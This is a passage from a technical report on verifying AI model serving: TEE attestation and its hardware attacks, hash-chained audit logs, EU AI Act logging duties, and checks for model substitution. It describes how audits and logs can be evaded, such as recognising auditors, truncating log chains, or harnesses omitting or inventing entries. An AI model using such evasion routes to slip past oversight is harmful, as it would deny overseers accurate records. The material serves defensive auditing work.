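Li and colleagues report a much smaller figure for their adapter service, a 0.94% increase in response time, but it covers only the additional encryption and communication around the model. It excludes the overhead of the TEE itself because both versions they compared ran inside an Intel TEE. Opening a connection took a median of 0.14 seconds, about half of it for attestation. The study used a model with 0.6 billion weights on an ordinary CPU, so its results provide little evidence about a large model on GPUs.

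Loading from memory, the method that closed the verify-then-load gap, took an estimated 8% longer than loading by name. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% interval from 10% faster to 30% slower. Any slowdown occurs only when the server starts.

### What attestation leaves out

A server can pass every check and still break its guarantee. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several ways this can happen.

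**The measured software may be malicious or faulty.** Attestation would correctly identify a server's software even if its developer had added a secret password that opens the restricted experts, or had made an honest mistake. Zhao and colleagues used fuzzing to find a fault that let one request corrupt another's answers. An attacker could exploit that fault just as well inside a TEE, by sending ordinary requests for the faulty code to process.

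**The application may record what it should keep private.** A TEE prevents the host from reading Ana's question in memory, but the server software can still log it and send the log elsewhere. For billing, Tinfoil's router sends the company each customer's API key, the model used and the number of tokens, but not the text. Customers can confirm this only because they can read the router's code and match it to the attestation report.

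**The person who controls key release may be compromised.** An administrator who adds a false reference value can have the key sent to a server they choose. Requiring a second person to approve changes helps, as it does for signing keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models offline except when a server needs to start.

**The host can still observe and interrupt the server.** Encryption hides the contents of memory, but the host may learn something from the server's timing or from which parts of memory it uses. Asad and colleagues say that current chips don't fully prevent such leaks. The host can also refuse to run the server.

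An attested server will also enforce a mistaken permission exactly as written. A boot measurement identifies the software on the machine but doesn't record how the server handled a particular request. To show that no restricted expert ran for Ben at 10:05, an operator still needs a record from the server.

### Physical attacks

Researchers have also defeated the hardware itself. The best-known recent attacks require physical access to a computer's memory:

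| Attack | Access needed | What failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Brief access to a memory module, and control of the host | AMD's attestation, so an altered virtual machine could pass as genuine | AMD issued firmware updates |
| Battering RAM (2025) | A device on the connection to DDR4 memory, and control of the host | Protection of memory in Intel's SGX, and attestation in AMD's SEV-SNP | Both companies said that physical attacks were outside the scope of their protection |
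| TEE.fail (2025) | A device on the connection to newer DDR5 memory, and control of the host | Secrecy of Intel's attestation keys, which also undermined checks on attached NVIDIA GPUs, and of keys inside AMD virtual machines | Intel and AMD again considered the attack out of scope |

The chip makers' reply is accurate, since they had excluded this kind of attack before the researchers published. It is also reasonable for many customers. A hospital worried about a remote intruder, or about a cloud employee who has administrator rights but can't enter the data centre, still gets most of the protection the TEE is meant to provide.

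The reply is less convincing when the party making the promise also owns the building. Asad and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Their design assumes that the company housing the machines will not tamper with the hardware, but that the company running the host software might be untrustworthy. In a commercial cloud, these are usually the same company. The same problem arises when an AI laboratory runs its own data centre and wants to prove to outsiders what its servers do.

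An attacker may not need access to the server they want to imitate. They could extract an attestation key from a similar machine that they own and use it to sign a false report that contains the approved measurements. A key service that accepted any genuine Intel processor would then send them the weights. The service can reduce this risk by accepting only processors on a list of machines in known data centres, but somebody has to keep the list accurate and guard the buildings.

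Outsiders also can't easily confirm that a chip matches its published design, which Gloria Z considers the biggest obstacle to using TEEs for verifying agreements about AI. Trusting Intel, AMD or NVIDIA may be acceptable for a company protecting ordinary business data, but RAND's conditions for the most dangerous models include protection against physical attack, which the hardware in the table doesn't provide. An operator that wants to meet SL4 or SL5 with these chips would have to supply that protection in some other way, such as with locks and guards, which a remote customer can't verify with an attestation report.

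## What should audit instrumentation record, and how is the record protected?

The operator gets a record of each request from audit instrumentation, the code that logs authorization decisions and what the model server executed.

### One request, field by field

The table shows invented records, with shortened hashes, for two requests that shared a batch. The service has private experts in layers 46 and 47.

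| Field | Ana's request | Ben's request | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48211 | 48212 | Notice a gap in the sequence |
| Request ID | q-7f3a | q-81c0 | Find the gateway's record of the same request |
| Time (UTC) | 10:05:02.113 | 10:05:02.118 | Look up the permissions in force |
| Account pseudonym | u-5c19 | u-e204 | Group an account's requests without its name |
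| Policy version | 12 | 12 | Repeat the decision |
| Decision | Allow | Deny | Compare it with what ran |
| Reason | Valid biology grant | No grant | Tell ordinary denials from faults |
| Manifest hash | 6d20… | 6d20… | Identify the weights |
| Software measurement | 51be… | 51be… | Identify the server's code |
| Tokens through private experts, per layer | 411 | 0 | Check non-participation |
| Tokens through public experts, per layer | 0 | 225 | Check that the counter was working |
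| Cached tokens reused | None | 64, tagged "denied" | Check cache separation |
| Result | Completed, 112 tokens in, 300 out | Completed, 90 tokens in, 200 out | Reconcile the counts |

A service like this denies almost every request access to the restricted experts and answers it with the public ones, as it did with Ben's. The operator therefore has to record ordinary traffic as well as the few requests that use restricted experts.

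An auditor can check the counts against each other. Ben's prompt and answer total 290 tokens, and the last one is never fed back into the model, which leaves 289 to account for. The server took 64 of these from the cache and ran the other 225 through the model. If the counter had shown only 150, the other 75 tokens would have gone through some path that the counter doesn't cover.

The reason field needs a separate code for each kind of denial. A "no grant" denial is routine, but a sudden run of "metadata missing" denials suggests that the gateway has stopped attaching decisions.

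*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance guidance usually asks for. The table covers most of them but omits the person who authorized an agent, a field that matters when Ana's agent sends the request. If the model can use tools, the record should also include the details that determine a tool's effect, such as an email's recipient. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a current IETF draft on agent identity requires a log to include the requested action but not these details.

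### Recording the decision and observing the execution

The policy fields record the gate's decision, and the token counts record what ran. If the code derived the counts from the decision, for example by writing "private tokens: 0" whenever the decision is "deny", the log would look correct even if the mask had failed.

Suppose a bug moves Ben's request into Ana's old row of the batch without updating the mask, so the private experts run for him. Code that copies the policy service's decision still records that Ben was denied and that no private experts ran. A counter at the experts detects his tokens, but attributes them to Ana if it matches rows to requests using the same outdated list. The counter therefore needs its own way of identifying whose row it is counting, as well as its own code.

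Huang and Singh kept their hooks separate from their route log to reduce the risk of a shared fault, and the hooks exposed an adapter gate that hadn't fully switched off. Separate code protects mainly against mistakes. If both pieces run in the same process, an attacker who takes over that process can falsify both results.

### Where to place counters and hooks

| Place | What it counts | What it can miss |
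|---|---|---|
| Routing code, after selection | Experts selected for each row | A GPU kernel that uses the wrong expert's weights |
| Hook on each expert | Calls that the software makes to that expert | Computation that doesn't go through the call |
| Inside the GPU kernel | Experts whose weights the kernel used | Other kernels that read the same weights |
| Network between machines | Tokens sent to machines that hold restricted experts | Anything that happens within one machine |

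Hooks work best when the software calls each part of the model in turn. To save time, production engines often compile the model into a fixed series of GPU operations. A hook attached before compilation may become part of that series, but one attached afterwards may never run. CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations once and then replay it, cause a similar problem because a Python hook runs during the recording but not during the replays.

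Kernel fusion, which combines several operations into one GPU program, can leave no separate expert call for a hook to detect. The operator can log the list of expert numbers that the engine passes to the fused kernel, but this list shows only which experts the engine requested. Finding out which weights the kernel used requires adding a counter to the kernel itself and retesting it after each optimization.

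A broken hook and a working mask both produce a count of zero. The operator should therefore regularly send authorized test requests and confirm that the private count rises by the expected amount. Huang and Singh reported hook counts for their Qwen model, but only route selections for the DeepSeek model, which they ran with PyTorch's compiler.

The added time depends on how many components the operator counts. Suppose a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and each hook takes 5 microseconds. Hooks on 32 experts add at most 0.16 milliseconds, while hooks on 1,500 adapter matrices add 7.5 milliseconds. A counter on the GPU is usually faster, but reading it can force the GPU to wait for the CPU, so it is better to add up the counts on the GPU and copy the totals once per request.

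Detailed logs also take up space. Huang and Singh's route audit has an entry for every token in each layer with private experts. At 16 bytes an entry, Ana's request needs about 13 kilobytes. A service handling 1,000 such requests a second would produce 1.1 terabytes a day, compared with 43 gigabytes for a 500-byte summary of each request. An operator could keep summaries for all requests and detailed traces for a sample. Sampling the summaries too would be a mistake, because a single exception would disprove the non-participation claim and a sample could easily miss it.

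### Writing the record before acting

A server that writes its record after sending the answer can lose the record in a crash. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a gate whose code appends an entry to a hash-chained log before returning any decision. The gate extends the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to call outside tools, and decides which tool servers an agent may connect to and which of their tools it may use.

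The log has four kinds of entry:

- The gate allowed a connection. The entry includes the server's security level and the key that vouched for it.
- The gate denied a connection, with the reason.
- A check failed in the permissive version of the software, which only warns. The entry includes the reason.
- The gate refused a tool, with the tool's name.

No entry type covers an allowed tool call. The gate repeats the server check before each call, which probably adds another "connection allowed" entry, but that entry doesn't name the tool. An investigator could learn that an agent had tried to delete every email in a mailbox, but not which permitted email tool it used next. "Connection allowed" also covers servers that passed the check and built-in connectors exempt from it. Separate codes would let an auditor tell them apart. Metere's company sells the software, and its tests confirmed the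 expected entries for an allowed connection, a denial and a warning.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, by contrast, logs only the tool requests it accepts. This is enough to show that each logged call had permission, but it leaves out repeated failed attempts to get in. It would also be unsuitable for Ana's service, where the operator needs to show that no private expert ran for a denied request.

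An inference server can log the decision in one entry before the first forward pass and the counts in another after the last. A decision with no matching counts indicates a crash or interference. If the log can't accept the first entry, a server that fails closed won't run the request. An attacker could therefore stop the service by filling the disk, but couldn't get unrecorded access this way.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

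Someone with access to the log may want to remove an embarrassing record. A hash chain makes this detectable by combining each record's hash *r* with the chain value before it:

L_i = H(L_(i−1), r_i)

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) implements a hash chain in a plain text file, with one event per line. The first event uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A short program replays the file and reports the first mismatch.

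The toy function H(x, y) = (3x + 7y) mod 101 is enough to show how it works. The chain starts at 0.

| Record | Hash of the record | Stored chain value | Value on replay without record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 21 | 50 | Deleted |
| 3 | 14 | 46 | 1 |
| 4 | 33 | 66 | 32 |

If an intruder deletes record 2, the replay gives 1 and 32 where the file has 46 and 66, so none of the later links match. However, an intruder who can rewrite the whole file can store 1 and 32 instead, and the shorter chain will pass the check. Including a secret key in the hash stops intruders who don't have the key, but not a dishonest operator who has it.

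Removing records from the end of the log is even easier. If the intruder removes record 4, the values 35, 50 and 46 still form a valid chain, with no gap in the record numbers. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain. Its checking program can therefore compare the log with a final value and record count kept elsewhere. Metere writes that an auditor who replays the chain can detect any removal, but for records removed from the end, this is true only if someone else holds a value later than the last one left in the log.

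The operator should publish the latest value and the count regularly, for example in a transparency log. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a design for robots that a language model controls, notes that the interval between publications determines how much recent history someone could remove unnoticed. At 1,000 requests a second and one publication a minute, someone could remove up to 60,000 records. *AuthGuard-R* suggests publishing after every privileged action if the risk is high.

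Outsiders also need to check that each published value extends the one before. Suppose an auditor holds the value 50, published after record 2, and the operator later publishes 66. The auditor asks for the hashes of records 3 and 4, which are 14 and 33, computes H(50, 14) = 46 and H(46, 33) = 66, and confirms that the new log continues the old one. The operator doesn't have to reveal the records' contents. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs only a few dozen hashes to compare two versions of a log with millions of records.

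### Events that never reached the log

All these methods protect only events that have been recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another hash-chained design for agents, states that it guarantees the integrity of the events it records but not that every event reaches the recorder.

Zhao proves that a log alone can't establish that it is complete. Suppose an agent sends two authorized emails and logs both. In a second case, it also sends an unauthorized email and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so someone who reads only the log can't tell whether every email was authorized. Signatures and published chain values don't help, because they can also be the same in both cases.

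Disproving a claim is easier. One authenticated email is enough if the record of permissions is complete and contains none that covers it. If the record is missing for that hour, the auditor can't conclude either way, because the missing part may have included a permission for the email.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI agent harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools. They made one harness omit a reply from its log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs. In a separate test, they altered logs from three harnesses and compared them with a second record that their own software kept outside the harness. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

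Omissions also happened by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model, and the logs looked complete. Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. Panels of human readers identified 37% of 115 altered logs by majority vote and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

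In Ana's service, the gateway can keep the second record. If it forwarded 10,000 requests in an hour and the model server logged 9,998, two server records are missing. The auditor should also look for server records with no matching request at the gateway, since those requests might have come through a forgotten endpoint. Neither comparison can reveal a request that bypassed the gateway and left no server record, so the network has to block every other route to the server.

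The gateway can confirm that Ben sent a request, but not which experts ran. In most systems, only code on the model server can record that, so the execution counts are only as reliable as the server's software. If the operator keeps the restricted experts on a separate machine, the network equipment in front of that machine can also count what reaches it.

### What the records reveal about users and policies

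The table's fields are sensitive even though they contain no prompt or answer. A competitor could learn from them that Ana's company has begun asking restricted biology questions every night. A thief could use a list of accounts with special access to choose whose credentials to steal, and the reason codes would help an attacker work out the policy. Detailed expert routes are more sensitive still because they can reveal much of the text, and Huang and Singh recommend access controls and retention limits for them.

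The simplest precaution is to record less. Zhao advises that a second record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim, so the gateway could keep a request ID and timestamp but not the user's text.

Pseudonyms help if the operator creates them with a secret key. An ordinary hash of an account name offers little protection, because anyone with a customer list can hash every name and look for a match. If the operator uses a keyed hash and changes the key each month, an auditor can see that one account made 40 requests in May but can't connect them to its requests in June. Misuse investigators may need to link requests across months, so the operator could keep the old keys for a limited time and require two people to approve their use.

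A system can delete the sensitive contents of old records without breaking the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for AI agents, encrypts those contents and includes only a hash of them in the chain. After the retention period, the system erases the encrypted contents, leaves the rest of the record in place and logs the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that a decision took place and what it was. If the contents are easy to guess, such as a yes or no, the operator should add a random value before hashing them and erase that value too.

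*Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts contents by default and lets the operator disclose events one at a time. If Ben disputes a denial, the operator can show an auditor his record without revealing Ana's.

Most outsiders need only totals. A monthly report could state that the service handled 40 million denied requests, that private experts ran in none of them and that 12 execution records were missing. But a total for a small group can reveal one member's usage. If only one company may use restricted chemistry, the chemistry total is that company's usage. Comparing two totals can also reveal one person's usage. If the report covers 25 users in May and the same users without Ana in June, the difference may show roughly how much she used the service. The operator can merge small groups, but readers still have to trust an auditor who has checked the totals against the underlying records.

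### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. Three of its articles matter here:

- **Article 12** requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor the system in use.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.
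- **Article 26** places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for the logs under its own control.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. One stated reason was that the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in section A of Annex I. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, education and credit assessment, and the Annex I products include medical devices, machinery and toys.

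The Omnibus didn't amend the text of Articles 12, 19 or 26. Under it, though, the European Commission may limit some requirements for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, so the duties for some products in the second group could change.

The Act's logging duties apply to Ana's service only if its use is high-risk. A service that ranks job applicants generally is high-risk, but a biology model isn't high-risk merely because a laboratory restricts it. If Ana's employer used a hosted model to rank applicants, it would have to keep the logs it controls, which probably wouldn't include the server's expert counts.

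The three articles leave most of this section's questions open. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified a match. The articles don't require a hash chain, a second record or any test of completeness, or specify whether a log should cover denied requests or the parts of a model that ran. Zhao similarly observes that Article 12 requires recording but doesn't identify which records would settle a particular claim.

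Two standards on logging for AI systems may supply some of the detail. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September.

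## Can a model's outputs be checked without trusting the server?

A customer who distrusts a provider has little reason to trust its logs. The usual suspicion is model substitution, in which a provider names one model and serves a cheaper or altered one. This is hard to detect from a single answer, because the customer receives only text and a smaller model may answer any one question just as well.

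*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found widespread model substitution. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. Providers can also save money more subtly by quantizing weights, skipping layers, activating fewer experts, shortening the context or reusing stored answers to similar questions (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds billing customers for hidden reasoning tokens that the model never produced, a fraud that doesn't change the answer.

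If Ana's service ran private experts for Ben, that would also be a substitution, because his answer would come from a model he isn't permitted to use. So a check on which computation produced an answer could also help with access control.

### Why honest answers differ

The simplest check is to run the same request on a trusted machine and compare the answers. But a server that runs the model correctly can fail this check, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. If the computer adds the two 1s first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258. Inference engines usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove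 them.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that even greedy decoding, which always selects the highest-scoring token, can produce different text from run to run, because the order of floating-point operations can change with the batch.

An engine can remove the variation between honest runs, but this makes it slower. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens in the ordinary way, verifies them afterwards and rolls back when it finds a mismatch. Most checks instead tolerate small differences. The verifier feeds the server's own tokens into its copy of the model, so that one difference can't change all the later text, and compares the scores at each position. Setting the tolerance requires measuring how much the scores vary between honest runs on different hardware and batch sizes. The check fails honest providers if the tolerance is too tight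 and passes a lightly quantized model if it is too loose.

### Recomputing sampled requests

A verifier who has the weights can check a sample of requests by recomputing them. This is faster than generating the answers again, because the verifier already has every token and can process them all in one pass.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) makes randomly sampled outputs comparable by having the server and the verifier use the same random seed. Without a shared seed, an honest model may select any of several tokens. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the random number is 0.75. A simple sampler gives A the range from 0 to 0.60 and B the range from 0.60 to 0.90, so it selects B. The verifier's machine might put the first boundary at 0.6003 instead, but it still selects B. The two machines disagree only when the random number falls in the tiny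 gap between their boundaries, so a server whose tokens often differ from the verifier's is probably running something else.

Karvonen and colleagues' method detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that it rated a quantized answer as more suspicious than an honest one in more than 99.9% of random pairs.

The two machines must also use their random numbers in the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of the engine Ollama, which doesn't draw a random number when filtering leaves only one possible token. If the verifier draws one anyway, its random numbers won't match the server's for the rest of the answer.

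TOPLOC, an earlier method, compares the model's internal activations instead of its choice of tokens. The server sends a short fingerprint of the activations, which the verifier recomputes. The fingerprint is a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar values for similar inputs, whereas SHA-256 would give unrelated values after the smallest rounding difference.

Song points out that these methods need a verifier who has the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Ana usually doesn't have the operator's weights or hidden instructions. The methods suit open models, or closed models whose developer gives a copy to a regulator. In the second case, Ana has to trust the regulator's report.

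### Proving the whole computation

A user can check an answer without access to the model's weights by verifying a cryptographic proof. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a Merkle root, and later proves that the model produced the answer from the user's prompt using those weights.

Checking such a proof takes much less work than repeating the computation, because a random test can expose an error in a large calculation. Suppose a provider claims that

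[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The verifier picks a random vector, say (1, 2), and multiplies it by the second matrix to get (17, 23), then by the first to get (63, 143). The claimed product times (1, 2) is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last result would have been (63, 145). For matrices with thousands of rows, this test is thousands of times cheaper than multiplying them. Proofs of inference often use a more elaborate random test called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about an enormous sum to a claim about one random point.

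These proofs usually need exact arithmetic, so *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converted three Qwen models to integer versions in which every rounding step is fixed. The proof works with remainders modulo a prime of about 2 billion, which could let a dishonest prover pass off a wrong sum as correct. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 = 9. Solberg's system therefore also proves that no value is large enough to wrap around.

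The table shows some proving times. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an older system. Solberg reports the speed of Anthropic's FlashProve, and the table's time for FlashProve is derived from that speed.

| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
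| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds |

Sable and FlashProve each ran on a single GPU. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, which is affordable for an occasional audit but not for every request. Each proof is 106 to 477 MiB and takes 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core.

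Sable doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely, so Sable is meant for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are much smaller, at about 18.8 MB. However, under its default policy, a proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. Another policy checks every token of an answer by a looser standard.

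The provider also has to serve the integer model, because the proof doesn't cover the original. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. On two standard benchmarks, however, the integer versions of the two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals.

In Song's design, the provider serves its ordinary floating-point model instead of an integer model, commits to a record of the computation, and proves that randomly chosen blocks of it are correct within rounding error. By default, the check can accept an answer when just under half of the computation is wrong. If at least half is wrong, each sample has at most a 1/2 chance of missing the errors, so the chance that 105 samples all miss them is at most 2^−105. A provider that made 2^64 attempts would have about a 2^−41 chance of getting such an answer accepted.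 Lowering the tolerated share of wrong computation to 10% takes about 6.6 times as many samples. Song, an independent researcher, reports that proving took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and hasn't yet finished the mathematical argument that this version keeps the weights secret.

### How many requests need an audit?

If a provider cheats often enough to save real money, an auditor can catch it by checking a small random sample. Suppose the provider alters 1% of requests and the check always recognises an altered one. The probability that 300 random audits find at least one is

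1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Auditing 300 requests works as well when the total is a billion as when it is a million. If the provider alters only 0.1%, 300 audits detect it just 26% of the time, and a 95% chance of detection requires about 3,000.

In practice, checks miss some altered requests. If *f* is the fraction of requests altered and *d* is the chance that a check detects an altered request, the probability of detecting at least one in *n* audits is 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*. With *f* = 1% and *d* = 1.3%, 300 audits have less than a 4% chance of detecting any, and a 95% chance requires about 23,000 audits.

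A check that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 300 audits of an honest provider. An auditor using it therefore has to compare the number of flags with the three expected by chance.

All of this assumes that the provider can't recognise audits. If it recognises all of them, it can serve the correct model each time and pass every audit. If it recognises 90%, the auditor's chance of success in the original example falls from 95% to 26%. A provider might recognise an auditor by an account, a network address or unnatural prompts.

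Audits are especially easy to recognise on access-controlled services, because operators vet users of restricted capabilities. An auditor would be easy to spot among 25 approved users. It would be safer to audit real customers' requests, chosen at random after the provider has committed to its record of each one.

### Committing before the audit

IMMACULATE combines random audits with commitments made in advance:

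1. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model.
2. While answering each request, the server records the scores at every discrete choice, such as the next token or the experts to run. It sends the user a hash of this record with the answer. A shorter version of the record stores only the selected options and takes about a kilobyte per token.
3. The auditor sends an ordinary-looking request, receives the answer and only then asks for a proof.
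4. The provider runs the full-precision model again, forcing it to make the recorded choices, and proves how far the original scores were from the new ones.

Guo and colleagues measure the distance as total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the server's probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and the reference gives 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, the distance is half of 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02, or 0.05. With a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions for honest servers, 1.7% for servers that used 8-bit weights, and 11% for servers that substituted the 8-billion-weight version.

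The check flags a request if too many of its positions exceed a threshold. It caught between 42% and 99% of requests with a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those with 8-bit quantization. Guo and colleagues estimate that it wrongly flags fewer than one honest request in 100,000. They tested only a few thousand requests and saw no false alarms, so this estimate depends on a statistical model of rare events.

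One proposal is to run 3,000 audits a day and reject a provider after four flags. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of those, the provider has at least a 30% chance of being rejected each day. Its chance of going 30 days without being rejected is then at most 0.7^30, or about 1 in 44,000.

Guo and colleagues' method slows ordinary service by at most 1%, but an audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference. Although they describe the method as working without trusted hardware, their prototype produces its proofs in an Intel TDX enclave, so an auditor still has to trust Intel. A cryptographic proof could replace the enclave but would take longer.

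Ziyang Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, explains why the commitment must come before any request for evidence. An earlier method, SVIP, asks for evidence of the model's internal state after the answer, so a dishonest provider can serve users with a cheaper model and run the advertised one only when asked for that evidence.

Liu's alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates the model's internal vector into a long list of features, most of them zero. For every token, the server records the 32 strongest features at one chosen layer and publishes a Merkle root over these records with the answer. The verifier opens random positions and compares them with 96 reference patterns from the advertised model.

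This method rejected all 17 attacks that Liu tried on models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. The best attack on the smallest model scored 2.78 times the rejection threshold. Liu set that threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, so the lack of false alarms in those runs isn't independent evidence that the method is accurate. The method's overhead is at most 2.1% when the server handles 32 requests at once.

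The commitment doesn't prove that the recorded features came from the computation that produced the answer. A provider could serve a cheaper model and also run the advertised one to produce the record. Liu replies that this would save only about 3% of the time that honest service takes. Guo and colleagues similarly assume a provider that wants to save money. Neither argument applies to an intruder who wants to give Ben a restricted capability, because the intruder isn't trying to save money.

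The random-opening method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes less computation than a full proof. For Llama-2-7B, the server commits to all its intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and later opens a random path through them. The client checks the path in about 12 milliseconds, but it also receives the weights along that path, so many audits would disclose many weights.

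### Testing identity from outside

An outsider can also check a provider using only the text it returns. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores responses with a local copy of the claimed model and looks for any that would be unusual at every sampling temperature. An audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes on a GPU. When a provider substituted another model in 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate reached 6.9% on the worst of 26 honest endpoints. At that rate, an honest provider audited monthly would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

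A test can be more accurate if the provider cooperates. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced SUMMARK, which checks the short summary of reasoning that some services show beside an answer. Before deployment, an auditor gets access to each model and uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the tokens in its vocabulary. The auditor then trains a LoRA adapter that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. The provider has to switch this adapter on whenever the model writes a summary.

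To test a summary, the auditor counts the chosen tokens and computes

Z = (count − expected count) / standard deviation

For example, if genuine summaries of a certain length contain 110 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 8, a summary with only 70 has a score of −5 and almost certainly came from another model. The tests covered seven substitutions among four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, SUMMARK detected an average of 99.9% of substituted summaries on mathematics, 100% on code and 97.5% on general questions.

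Attacks on the summary's wording were more successful. Translating it into another language and back reduced detection on mathematics to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. A provider that trained its own adapter on genuine summaries could fool the test up to 63% of the time. SUMMARK was also unreliable at detecting quantization in the smallest model, where it caught only 3.6% of the 8-bit version's summaries on code.

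The access requirements are hard to meet. The provider must be able to use the adapter without copying its weights, so somebody has to run it in a protected service, and the auditor's key must stay secret. Even with these protections, the test covers only the summary. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model and the summary with the right one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that detecting this would require additional controls.

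### Audits inside protected hardware

A developer may be willing to have its model tested but not to hand over the weights, while the auditor may want to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put both in a TEE:

1. If the model is too large, a TEE quantizes it and signs a statement that links the original's hash to the smaller version's.
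2. The developer and the auditor each verify a TEE's attestation, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed result in a transparency log.
3. Another TEE serves the model to users after checking that its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a statement that links the model, prompt, answer and test result.

The third step prevents a developer from passing the audit with one model and serving another. The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. In the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues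 give a factor of 21.7, which matches their figures for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

Most of this overhead comes from using a CPU. A current GPU with a confidential mode should add far less, given the small slowdown NVIDIA measured. All three steps still depend on the hardware maker.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) applies a similar arrangement to questions that a benchmark can't answer, such as whether private source code does what its owner claims. An AI auditor in a TEE reads the code, and an outside verifier asks it questions. The auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. A limit of 40 questions keeps the total to 80 bits, which is too little to reconstruct the code. The owner commits to the hash of every file at the start, and both sides sign a hash-chained record of what the auditor read.

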